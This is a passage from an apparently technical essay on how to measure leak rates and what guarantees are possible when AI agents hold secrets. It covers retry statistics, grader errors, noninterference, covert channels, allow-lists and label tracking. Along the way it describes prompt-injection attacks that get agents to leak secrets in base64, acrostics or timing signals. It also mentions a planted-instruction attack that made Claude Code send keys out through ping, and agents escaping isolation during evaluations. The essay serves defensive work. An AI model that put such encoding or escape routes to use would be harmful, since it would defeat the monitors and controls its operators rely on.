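The values in the last column are higher than the formula predicts because there are only five versions. After trying and discarding a useless one, an attacker chooses from four that average 65%. If there were an unlimited supply of new versions averaging 52%, discarding one would not raise the average of the rest, and the formula would be correct.

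The 96% also depends heavily on the page. The five versions of Rahman and Kim's other page had an average success rate of 14% and a maximum of 70%, so one version worked 70% of the time and the other four never worked. Trying three of those five versions, chosen at random, would succeed 42% of the time.

Dependence also matters when several agents handle the same secret. Tapwal and colleagues calculate the chance that no agent repeats the secret by multiplying each agent's chance of not repeating it. They call the independence assumption conservative because once one agent has repeated the secret in shared notes, later agents are more likely to repeat it. But those later leaks don't change the chance of at least one leak, since the first has already happened. Suppose the first agent leaks 10% of the time and the second leaks exactly when the first does. Both then leak 10% of the time, so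 the formula gives a 19% chance of at least one leak, but the true chance is 10%.

### Predicting many tries from a few

A tester who knows how much the chance of success varies between requests can predict the effect of repeated tries much better. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this variation to predict the effect for attacks that seek harmful answers. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.

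When all requests have the same chance of success, the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks by a constant factor with every try. Under the Beta assumption, it shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to N^(−α) after N tries. For example, if 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 40% × (100/1,000)^0.3 = 20% will not have succeeded after 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the independence formula to each request's observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed, but many of those requests succeeded later.

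The parameters apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to estimate them. Feng and colleagues warn that a different set of requests may change the parameters and every prediction based on them. An attacker who switches to a new encoding changes the set of requests.

### The tester's average and the attacker's best

Testers usually report the mean miss rate over all the attacks they tried, but an attacker who can pick the most effective attack succeeds at the highest miss rate. Adding attacks that the classifier easily catches widens the gap between the two. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of leaks in each of eight encodings and 60% in a ninth, for a mean of 7.6%. If the tester adds 20 more encodings with a miss rate of 1% each, the mean falls to 3.0%, but an attacker who uses the ninth encoding still succeeds 60% of the time.

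Even the highest leak rate found in a test can be too low, because the tester may not have found the best attack. For example, 13 framings produced no leaks in 130 tries. But when Rahman and Kim put four of the same ideas into a page that already worked with a different framing, the secret leaked in 10 of 40 tries, and one of the four ideas worked 60% of the time. The earlier bound of 2.9% was correct for framings on freshly written pages, but it didn't apply to an attacker who started from a working page.

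A confidence bound calculated from a sample of encodings applies to a wider population only if the sample was drawn at random from that population. Nobody can draw at random from the encodings that attackers will invent, so testing more encodings does not turn a measured rate into a guarantee.

A decoder cannot cover every possible encoding either. In the earlier example of a narrative encoding, 26 household objects stood for the letters of the alphabet. Those objects can be matched to the letters in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A decoder that stored a billion of these matchings would cover a negligible share of them, and the sender could use animals or street names instead. Protection against unknown encodings has to come from limits on what the AI system can send or know.

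### When two rates are comparable

A difference in attack success rates may come from how the testers counted successes. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two methods for getting harmful answers from Llama 2, which scored 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they generated only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses, so the extra responses alone gave the first method a large advantage.

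Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition could explain. They sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 and generated 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 attack methods in the other study. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but repeating a request seems to work nearly as well as the best attack method.

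Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One randomly changes letters and capitals in the request, and the other uses a trained model to write extra text. The random changes did worse on the first try but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

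The ranking of two defences can also reverse when an attacker retries. Suppose each request has a 2% chance of getting past defence A on each try, while defence B always lets through the same 5% of requests and blocks the rest. A looks better on a single try. But if the attacker picks one request and repeats it 100 times, he has an 87% chance of getting it past A at least once, and still only a 5% chance of getting it past B.

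Errors by the judge can create a difference where there is none. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

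When leaks are rare, even a judge that seldom flags harmless outputs can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 1% of outputs leak and the judge recognises 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, the measured leak rate will be about 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the reported leaks will be mistakes. A judge that can't read an encoding lowers the measured rate instead, because it counts successful leaks as failures.

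A test can also count successes that do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another study had used as examples of political activity forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They judged one clearly forbidden, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Sahu and colleagues' leak rates have the same problem, since they include leaks of harmless rules.

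### Changes after the test

A measured rate applies only to the system and the attacks as they were at the time of the test. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly one kind of detector goes out of date. They collected 3,900 attack prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

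Nobody had designed those attacks to beat this detector, so the figures show that a detector can get much worse simply because attackers in general move on to new methods. The figures themselves don't transfer to output classifiers for secrets, because this detector checked incoming requests for attempts to get harmful answers.

When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications as labels, the miss rate over the whole period was 0.3%, compared with 4% without retraining, both at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This kind of retraining works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that misses a completely new attack labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label.

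A new model can change the leak rate even if the classifier and the attacks stay the same. In Rahman and Kim's tests, one framing succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini, while another succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o mini and never on GPT-4o. An operator who switched from either model to the other would remove one weakness and add another. More capable models can also write encodings that older ones get wrong. The decoding guard had a 0% leak rate for base32, but GPT-4o could not produce base32, so the rate may be higher for a model that can.

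New tools have a similar effect, because an agent that gains access to programs or email can encode and send the secret in ways the original test did not cover.

A longer secret can raise or lower the rate. Encoding a whole client file takes far more text than encoding six characters, so the model is more likely to make a mistake and the attacker may need many replies. But the attacker may want only one fact from the file. If a reply has a 0.1% chance of revealing each of 50 facts, independently, the chance that it reveals at least one is 4.9%. A test with a short password measures neither effect.

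### Ten leaks in a million outputs

When leaks are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose only ten of a million outputs leak a secret and the false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the rate Chauhan and Revankar report for their probe. The classifier will flag about 15,000 harmless outputs. If it catches nine of the ten leaks, about one in 1,670 flagged outputs is a real leak.

A reviewer who spends one minute on each flagged output needs 250 hours to find the nine leaks. For half of the flagged outputs to be real leaks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0009%. A test would need about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms to show even that the rate is at most 0.001%, by the same bound that applies when a test finds zero leaks.

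Rare leaks also make it hard to measure the miss rate in daily use. At ten leaks per million outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of containing a leak. An operator who reads that sample and finds no leak learns very little about the classifier. Planting canaries gives the tester enough leaks to count, but the tester designed those leaks, so they may differ from real ones.

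### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure that never occurred in testing. Two requests can both fail to produce an unwanted output on the first try, even if one has a 5% chance of producing it and the other a 0.001% chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates this probability for each request, either from the model's word probabilities or by generating many responses.

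Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as the collection of requests grows. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is fairly regular. They take the ten highest probabilities in a small test, transform each probability p into −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger collection.

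In a test on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but it is a wide margin for a promise to a client, since a forecast of 1% would be consistent with a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

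The method also assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and they list this as a limitation. Their forecasts therefore suit accidental leaks to ordinary users better than leaks to a determined attacker.

### What rates are good for

Rates are useful for comparing two checks that face the same attacks, as an operator must do when deciding whether to install an update. Suppose the old version of a classifier misses 20 of 1,000 leaking outputs and the new version misses 35. The confidence intervals for the two rates, 1.3% to 3.1% and 2.5% to 4.8%, overlap, but that doesn't show that the difference is due to chance. Both versions scored the same outputs, so the operator can look at the ones on which they disagree. Say 15 leaks got past both versions, 5 got past only the old one and 20 got past only the new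 one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly worse on attacks of this kind.

A rate can also support an estimate of risk if the attacker has few tries. Even if the tries are not independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is never more than the sum of their individual chances. If no request the attacker can send has more than a 0.3% chance of working, ten tries give him at most a 3% chance. The 0.3% is difficult to justify because it has to hold for his best request, not just for the average one in a test. The operator also has to consider how many attackers there are. If 1,000 attackers each have a 3% chance, about 30 would succeed.

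A low leak rate can be enough, even without a limit on tries, if each try costs the attacker more than he can expect to gain from it. If the secret is worth $1,000 to him and each try has a 0.1% chance of success, a try is worth $1 on average. He loses money if it costs more, for example because the operator closes his paid account after every blocked message. This argument works for a discount code, but not for a secret worth millions or an attacker who doesn't care about money.

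Tracing attackers reduces the risk more. Suppose an employee tries to extract a client's file from an internal assistant. Each try has a 0.1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance of getting him caught, which ends the attack. His chance of succeeding before he is caught is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 5), or about 2%, even if he keeps trying indefinitely. If he could not be caught, he would eventually succeed at the same leak rate. The same is nearly true of an outsider who can open a new account after each alarm.

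## What a guarantee would require

A guarantee is a claim about every attack the threat model allows, so one successful attack disproves it. Because those attacks include ones nobody has thought of, the guarantee has to follow from how the system works.

### Noninterference

The best-known claim of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined for systems with several users in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). As summarised by SRI, the research institute where they worked, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

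The formal version treats the system as a machine that changes state when users give commands and shows each user some output. Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after w, and w∖G for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group H if

out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. The members of H see exactly what they would have seen if G had never touched the machine. Suppose G can create and edit a file, but its commands must not interfere with user u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system has to keep telling u that there is no such file, whatever G does.

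For a stored secret, it is easier to compare two values of the secret, as Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, do. The system is safe if, for any two possible codes k and k′ and every series of messages x,

reply(k, x) = reply(k′, x).

If the model makes random choices, the two sides are probability distributions, and these have to be equal.

Noninterference is a property of the whole system, so it can't be established by reading a single reply. The reply "b2Fr" is harmless if the system would have sent it whatever the secret was, while "Have a nice day" is a leak if the system sends it only when the secret begins with a digit. A filter that blocks a reply only when it contains the actual secret also breaks noninterference, because whether it blocks a given reply depends on the secret.

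A proof of noninterference covers only the outputs that the formal description includes. Goguen and Meseguer note that users may also learn things outside the system, but do not try to describe those things. If the description leaves out how long each reply takes, the proof does not rule out leaks through timing.

### Deliberate release

Strict noninterference is too strong for many useful systems. A login page has to respond differently to the right password and a wrong one, so even a failed attempt rules out one possible password. Researchers use the term "declassification" for deliberately releasing part of a secret.

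A guarantee is still possible if the operator states exactly what the system may release. Any two secrets that agree on the released part must then produce identical replies. For example, if someone tries to log in with the guess "k7Qm2x", the reply must be the same for every possible secret code except "k7Qm2x" itself. A page that displayed "wrong, but the first character is right" would break this rule.

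Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy that covers only one of these can fail. In their example, a shop is allowed to reveal four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, he can collect all 16 over four purchases.

Their analysis also explains why a policy can't treat releasing an encoded secret as less serious than releasing the secret itself. A policy that permits the release of a reversible function of the secret also permits the release of the secret, so a rule that allows the code in base64 also allows it in plain text. Hashing, which turns a text into a fixed-length string that is hard to reverse, offers little protection for a short secret, because an attacker who has the hash of the six-character code can hash all 57 billion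 candidates and look for the match.

Alpay and Alpay adapt noninterference to agents that read untrusted documents. Their definition requires that replacing a harmless document with a malicious one containing the same permitted information change the probability of a violation by at most a small number ε. This allows some failures, but unlike a measured rate, this limit must hold for every attacker with realistic computing power.

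### Why a filter cannot be certain what a text means

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter that judges outputs by their meaning could give a guarantee. Their filter divides all texts up to some length into permitted and forbidden ones, and replaces each forbidden text with a permitted one such as a refusal. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any rewriting of it that the recipient can reverse.
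- The model can apply any reversible rewriting that the user describes.
- The filter does not know which rewritings the recipient can reverse.

Under these assumptions, the filter has to permit every text or none.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the filter permits text A, "Welcome to our service", and forbids text B, which states the code. There is a reversible rule that swaps A and B and leaves all other texts alone. The model could have produced A by applying this rule to B, and the recipient might know the rule. By the first assumption, the filter then has to forbid A, although it permits it. The same argument works for any permitted text and any forbidden one. (Glukhov and colleagues use two equally large sets of texts, but one text from each is enough.)

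A reply might also be a short program that prints the secret when run, so a filter would have to work out what the program does. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Instructions for encoding a reply are also a kind of program, so the same problem affects filters that read requests.

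Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A filter could also avoid the problem by rejecting every program it can't verify, but it would then reject many harmless ones too. The argument about rewriting is more relevant in practice because it holds for texts of limited length.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't determine how often a filter will be wrong. Any welcome letter could encode a secret, though almost none do. A classifier can still stop most base64 strings and accidental disclosures, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that such detectors can make attacks harder.

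The second assumption may also fail, because models make mistakes when they encode text. The theorem covers only filters that judge one output at a time. Glukhov and colleagues say it does not apply in its strict form to checks that also read the requests. They did not study checks that read the model's internal state. They expect both kinds of check to have other weaknesses.

The theorem also doesn't fully address the problem of protecting a code, because an attacker would have to know B, which contains the code he wants, to write the rule that swaps A and B. A useful rule has to work for a code he doesn't know, so it needs a different permitted reply for each possible code. If the system always sends the same welcome message, the recipient learns nothing, whatever rules he knows. The number of different replies the system can send therefore limits how much can leak.

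### Counting the possible replies

An attacker can eventually extract any secret if the system is permitted to give two different replies, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no questions. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a filter that approves both replies cannot stop this, but an operator can limit how many replies the attacker receives.

If the system can send only N different replies, each reply carries at most log₂ N bits. A series of T replies can take at most Nᵀ forms, so it carries at most T × log₂ N bits.

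The same count limits the attacker's chance of success. He has to decide on a guess for each series of replies he might see, so a single guess can be right for at most Nᵀ of the M possible codes. If all codes are equally likely and he knows nothing else about the code, his chance of guessing it is at most

Nᵀ ÷ M.

This holds for every attack, including those where each question depends on earlier answers. For the six-character code, M is about 57 billion. The table shows the limits when every reply is yes or no.

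| Replies | Highest chance with one guess | Highest chance with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 20 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 30 | 1.9% | 18.9% |
| 33 | 15.1% | no limit |
| 36 | no limit | no limit |

An operator could replace the code with a new random one after every 20 replies. An attacker with one guess would then have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of guessing any particular code. The 20 replies must be counted across all users, since attackers can share what they learn.

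N has to be the number of outcomes the attacker can tell apart. If the system sometimes refuses to answer, a refusal is a third possible reply. If the attacker can distinguish four delays, each reply counts as four outcomes.

| What the attacker can distinguish | Possibilities per reply | Bits per reply | Replies needed for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 36 |
| Yes, no or refusal | 3 | 1.58 | 23 |
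| Yes or no, with four delays | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Yes, no or refusal, with four delays | 12 | 3.58 | 10 |

For free text, the limit is too high to be useful. Even a ten-word reply with each word chosen from a list of 1,000 could carry almost 100 bits, nearly three times as many as the code contains.

A limit on the average number of bits leaked can be misleading. A system that reveals the whole code in one session out of 100, and nothing in the others, leaks only about 0.36 bits per session, but it gives an attacker a 1% chance of getting the code in one session. A single yes-or-no answer can leak a full bit, yet it gives the attacker at most a 1 in 28 billion chance of guessing the code. An operator who wants to protect a password should therefore limit the chance of a correct guess as well as the number of bits.

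### Channels that nobody meant to provide

Counting every signal was difficult long before language models existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem.

The program can still leak data when messages and shared files are blocked. Its owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and another program can detect the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called this second kind of route a covert channel, meaning a channel that nobody intended for communication.

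Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into each channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to hide its real pattern of work. Because this can waste computing resources, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels instead for customers who can accept some leakage. A guarantee about covert channels assumes that the designers have listed them all, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously do so for a system of even moderate complexity.

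The same remedies exist for AI agents. Metere describes two ways of hiding the timing of messages. A random delay makes the signal harder to read, but an attacker can compensate by repeating the signal. Releasing messages on a fixed schedule makes the intervals between them independent of anything the agent does, which closes the timing channel but makes urgent messages wait.

### Moving the protection outside the model

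Some designs protect a secret without having to recognise it in the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets out the principle behind them, which is to treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an unknown program, and have a separate component called a reference monitor check every action against a security policy.

The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it assumes that the monitor works correctly, that the agent can't bypass it, and that the policy expresses what the operator intended. The last assumption is hard to satisfy because the policy has to change with the agent's task, and the paper describes verifying it as an open research problem. These assumptions can fail. In an incident that the paper discusses, OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to escape their isolation during internal evaluations, and compromised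 systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Keeping the secret out of the model's input

The simplest design never gives the model the secret. If everything the model receives would be the same whatever the secret was, its output can't depend on the secret, so no request or encoding can extract it.

This works well for credentials. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the software that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, and the model receives only decoys. The agent can request a database search without having the password, because the software adds it when carrying out the request.

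The guarantee assumes that the secret does not come back to the model by another route, such as an error message that includes the password. Alpay and Alpay express the remaining risk as a bound. Let q be the probability that the secret stays in the model's input despite the defence, and δ the highest probability that the model produces the secret by chance when it is absent. The probability of an exact leak is then at most

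q + (1 − q)δ.

For a random six-character code and a short reply, δ is negligible. If the removal step fails for 1% of inputs (q = 0.01), the bound is therefore about 1%, and the operator has to reduce q to lower it.

Hiding the password from the model doesn't stop an attacker from using it through the agent. For example, a planted instruction could make the agent search the database and send out a client's file. The design also fails when the model has to read the secret to do its work, as it does when summarising a confidential file.

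### Allow-lists of destinations

An allow-list contains the addresses to which an agent may send data, and the monitor blocks data sent anywhere else. This guarantees that the agent sends nothing to an unlisted address, whatever form the secret takes.

Rahman and Kim report a leak rate of 0% for this design, which follows from how the design is defined. The list also works against attacks that mislead the model about where data is going. When a planted page used an address that resembled a trusted one, GPT-4o sent the secret in 70% of trials. A program that compares the full address with a list would distinguish the two.

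The monitor has to cover every route out of the system, including those that don't look like messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Planted instructions made the agent read secret keys and use ping to pass them to the attacker through the internet's address directory.

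An allow-list also requires destinations that attackers can't read. If an attacker can read a shared folder on the list, the agent can send the secret there in any encoding. An allow-list gives no protection when the attacker is the user, because the system has to send its replies to the user.

An agent limited to a fixed list of recipients can't contact anyone new. That hardly matters if it only files reports in one internal system, but it rules out answering emails from the public. Rahman and Kim did not measure how many real tasks could work with a fixed list.

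### Separating the reader from the secret

Another design divides the agent into two parts. A planner holds the secret and decides which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. A reader summarises the untrusted text, but can't access the secret or control the tools. Instructions planted in a web page can distort the summary, but they can't reach the planner, which is the only part that could send the secret.

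Rahman and Kim tested a simple version with Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with two defences that leave the secret and the untrusted text in the same model. One marks the web page as untrusted input. The other, SecAlign, also uses a model trained to ignore instructions in such input. The table shows how often the secret leaked.

| Defence | Reframed requests | Held-out encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
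| Untrusted text marked as such | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Planner and reader | 0% | 0% |

The differences among the first three rows are too small and variable to rank those defences. SecAlign did stop all 20 attempts at a simpler attack, an instruction to print a particular phrase. The ordinary model printed the phrase every time.

The planner and reader leaked nothing in 80 reframed attacks and 30 attacks with a held-out encoding. For plainly worded attacks, the paper reports no leaks in 100 trials but also mentions one slip by the planner in 100, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Such a slip is possible because the design stops outsiders from influencing the planner but doesn't prevent the planner's own mistakes. To prevent those too, an operator has to restrict what the planner can send.

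The measured loss of usefulness was small. Nine of ten summaries of harmless pages named their main people or things. With only ten pages, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Summarising is also an easy case, because the planner can choose its steps without knowing what the page says. An agent asked to do whatever an email requests can't plan that way. If the planner reads the summary before deciding what to do, planted instructions may reach it through the summary. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL, the more elaborate design they based theirs on, loses considerably more usefulness on such tasks.

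### Tracking labels on data

Label tracking, also known as information flow control, follows the secret through the system. The software labels the code as confidential when it enters, and anything computed from the code receives the same label. The monitor refuses to send labelled data to anyone without permission to receive it. Since the label depends on where the data came from, encoding the code in base64 or hiding it in an acrostic does not remove the label.

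The guarantee requires the software to label every secret correctly and to pass the labels on at every step. This is feasible in an ordinary program because each line specifies which values it combines. But any word of a language model's output may depend on any part of its input, so the safe rule is to label the whole output as secret if any of the input is. The system would then have to block even a welcome letter to an outsider once the model has read the code.

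An operator could allow exceptions, but each one is a declassification, and someone has to decide whether it is safe. If a classifier makes that decision, the guarantee is no stronger than the classifier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separating different sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem. Rahman and Kim recommend label tracking when destinations are open, but they did not test it, so their results don't measure its drawbacks.

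### Guarantees about something else

Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't cover missed leaks. One is conformal calibration, which Chauhan and Revankar use to set the threshold of their decoy detector.

Suppose an operator scores 999 harmless outputs and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The next harmless output brings the total to 1,000 scores. If it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

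The calculation uses no leaking outputs, so it gives no limit on the miss rate. A detector that gave every output a random score would satisfy the same limit on false alarms and miss about 99% of leaks. Calibrating on leaking outputs would limit misses only if new leaks resembled those examples. An attacker who invents a new encoding breaks that assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability. Even the limit on false alarms can fail if users' requests change.

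Chauhan and Revankar make a similar distinction about the decoys. They generate the decoys with differential privacy, which limits how much any one real credential can influence the generator. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't tell a decoy from a real credential. If the attacker can't tell them apart, and the model's input contains one real credential and nine decoys, a random choice will be a decoy 90% of the time. If something in the context reveals which one works, the chance of picking a decoy can fall to zero.

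### Where classifiers are still needed

The main argument for classifiers is that many tasks require sending free text to recipients who aren't known in advance. For example, a sales agent might negotiate by email with new customers and have to keep secret the lowest price its company will accept. It needs that price to negotiate, so the operator can't keep it out of the system. The customers are strangers, so an allow-list doesn't help. Label tracking would block every email written by a model that had read the price. A classifier can at least stop an email that states the price outright, and it may catch some hints.

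The operator can still guarantee parts of the system, for example by keeping the agent's email password out of the model's input. The operator could also divide the negotiation between two components. The first has access to the lowest price and chooses from ten moves, such as accepting, refusing or making one of eight counter-offers. The second receives only the chosen move and the previous emails, and writes the next email. However it is worded, that email can reveal at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about the price. The emails would be less persuasive, because the second component couldn't refer to the company's real costs.

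Even this limit may be too weak for a small secret. If the lowest price is one of 100 round figures, it contains only 6.6 bits, so two emails could in principle reveal it. A classifier wouldn't help much, because each counter-offer would look like ordinary bargaining. The operator would have to allow fewer moves or accept that a patient customer may work out the price.

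## How a leak rate should be reported

Operators choosing a classifier often see a single percentage and have to decide whether it applies to their own system. The table lists what else a report should include and the mistake each item helps a reader avoid.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Type and length of the secret | Applying a rate for a six-character code to a client's file |
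| What counts as a leak: exact, partial, encoded or inferable | Counting an encoded leak as a success for the defence |
| The attacker's knowledge, access and attempt budget | Assuming that real attackers know as little as the simulated ones |
| The unit counted | Confusing the share of messages that succeed with the share of attackers who do |
| Encodings used in training and encodings held out | Expecting the same score on a new encoding |
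| Counts and intervals as well as percentages | Reading no leaks in 20 tries as no risk |
| The worst result for each attack family, beside the mean | Overlooking one weak spot among many easy tests |
| Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Judging a persistent attacker by his first try |
| False alarms on ordinary traffic and on innocent requests to encode text | Buying a check that blocks legitimate work |
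| Versions and test dates | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Who ran the test and who paid for it | Overlooking an interest in a good result |

### Definitions, families and exclusions

Researchers use "attack success rate" for different measurements. *AttackEval* (2026) uses it for the share of malicious prompts that pass a filter and reach the model. If a filter lets through 40% of these prompts but the model refuses them all, no secret leaks.

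Thousands of successful attacks may be rewordings of a single attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers then trained one copy of a small model to resist each collection. Against new attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers attribute this partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few techniques. A report should therefore group attacks by technique and give the counts for each group.

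The report should also include trials that crash or time out. If a tester drops 100 of 1,000 trials and finds nine leaks in the other 900, the leak rate is 1%. If all the dropped trials had leaked, the rate over all 1,000 would be 10.9%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, lists incomplete trials with the reason for excluding them. It also counts an adaptive attack of several rounds as one trial, since its rounds are not separate attacks.

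*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard success rate gives an attack that works immediately the same weight as one that uses the whole attempt budget. The paper proposes a single score that gives less weight to slower successes. Separate rates for several budgets are more useful to operators, who can look up the one closest to the limit they enforce.

Even a correct alarm can stop an agent from finishing its user's task. PromptGuard, a detector in another test that Help Net Security describes, discards every email or document it flags, including any data the agent needs. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. A report should describe what happens to the task after a block.

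Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan, the security company that owns the tracker, says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also releasing 12 tests it developed with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Readers should know about a tie like this, even though it doesn't make a result wrong.

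### Deciding whether an output leaked

The grader is the person or program that decides whether each test output revealed the secret. If the grader can't decode a leak, it records that leak as a success for the defence.

The invented example below has 40 outputs that reveal the six-character code: 10 in plain text, 20 in base64 and 10 in acrostics. The classifier blocks all the plain-text leaks, half of the base64 ones and none of the acrostics, so it releases 20 of the 40. The table shows the miss rate that each of three graders would measure.

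| Grader | Leaks found | Of these, released | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact code | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Search after decoding base64 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Reader who knows the attacker's encodings | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Searching for an exact canary takes little compute, and a hit is hard to dispute. The search suits tests of accidental copying but misses every encoded leak.

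Running known decoders on the output extends the search to the encodings they can reverse. This works best when the tester chose the encoding and knows how to reverse it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a looser check to test whether a model followed planted instructions to encode text. It counts any base64 that decodes as a success, which is enough to show that the model followed the instructions. A test for leaks also has to compare the decoded text with the secret, since the model may have encoded something else.

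In the third method, the tester gives the output to a person or model who tries to recover the secret. Because this reader stands in for the attacker's partner, the tester should supply any encoding rule the partner would know. To detect hints, the tester can ask the reader to pick the real secret from ten candidates. A reader who is right well over 10% of the time is learning something from the outputs, even if nobody can say how. The method is slow, and a reader's failure to recover the secret may only mean that the reader was not skilled enough.

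Strict rules for success can also hide encoded leaks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compares the agent's tool call with the one the attacker wanted. The right tool earns 0.4 points, and the arguments account for the other 0.6. An attack counts as a success only if it scores above 0.99. Suppose the attacker wants an email with a specific recipient and subject, and the secret as its text. If the agent sends that email with the secret in base64, and the encoded text has nothing in common with the target text, the attempt scores 0.82 and counts as a failure. The rule suits a test of whether an attacker can dictate an exact action, but it would undercount leaks.

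Graders can also report false successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that each extra try gives a model judge another chance to do so. The paper also warns that if a test stops at the first reported success, the judge's decisions determine which replies others can check. Requiring the attacker to submit the code, as the 2024 contest did, removes nearly all false successes.

Some secrets also appear in replies by coincidence, especially if they are common words. So Alpay and Alpay run each test with and without the attack, and subtract the second rate from the first. If a password appears in 8% of replies with the attack and 5% without it, the attack accounts for three percentage points.

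An agent can pass a leak test simply by failing at its task. Baek, Noh and colleagues accounted for this in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint study by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. One question was whether an email to an outside company contained internal notes. If the agent never sent the email, they recorded "not applicable" and left the question out of the safety score. In one set of runs, 67 of 350 questions were not applicable. The agent passed 227 of the other 283, or 80.2%. Counting the 67 as passes would have raised its score to 84.0%.

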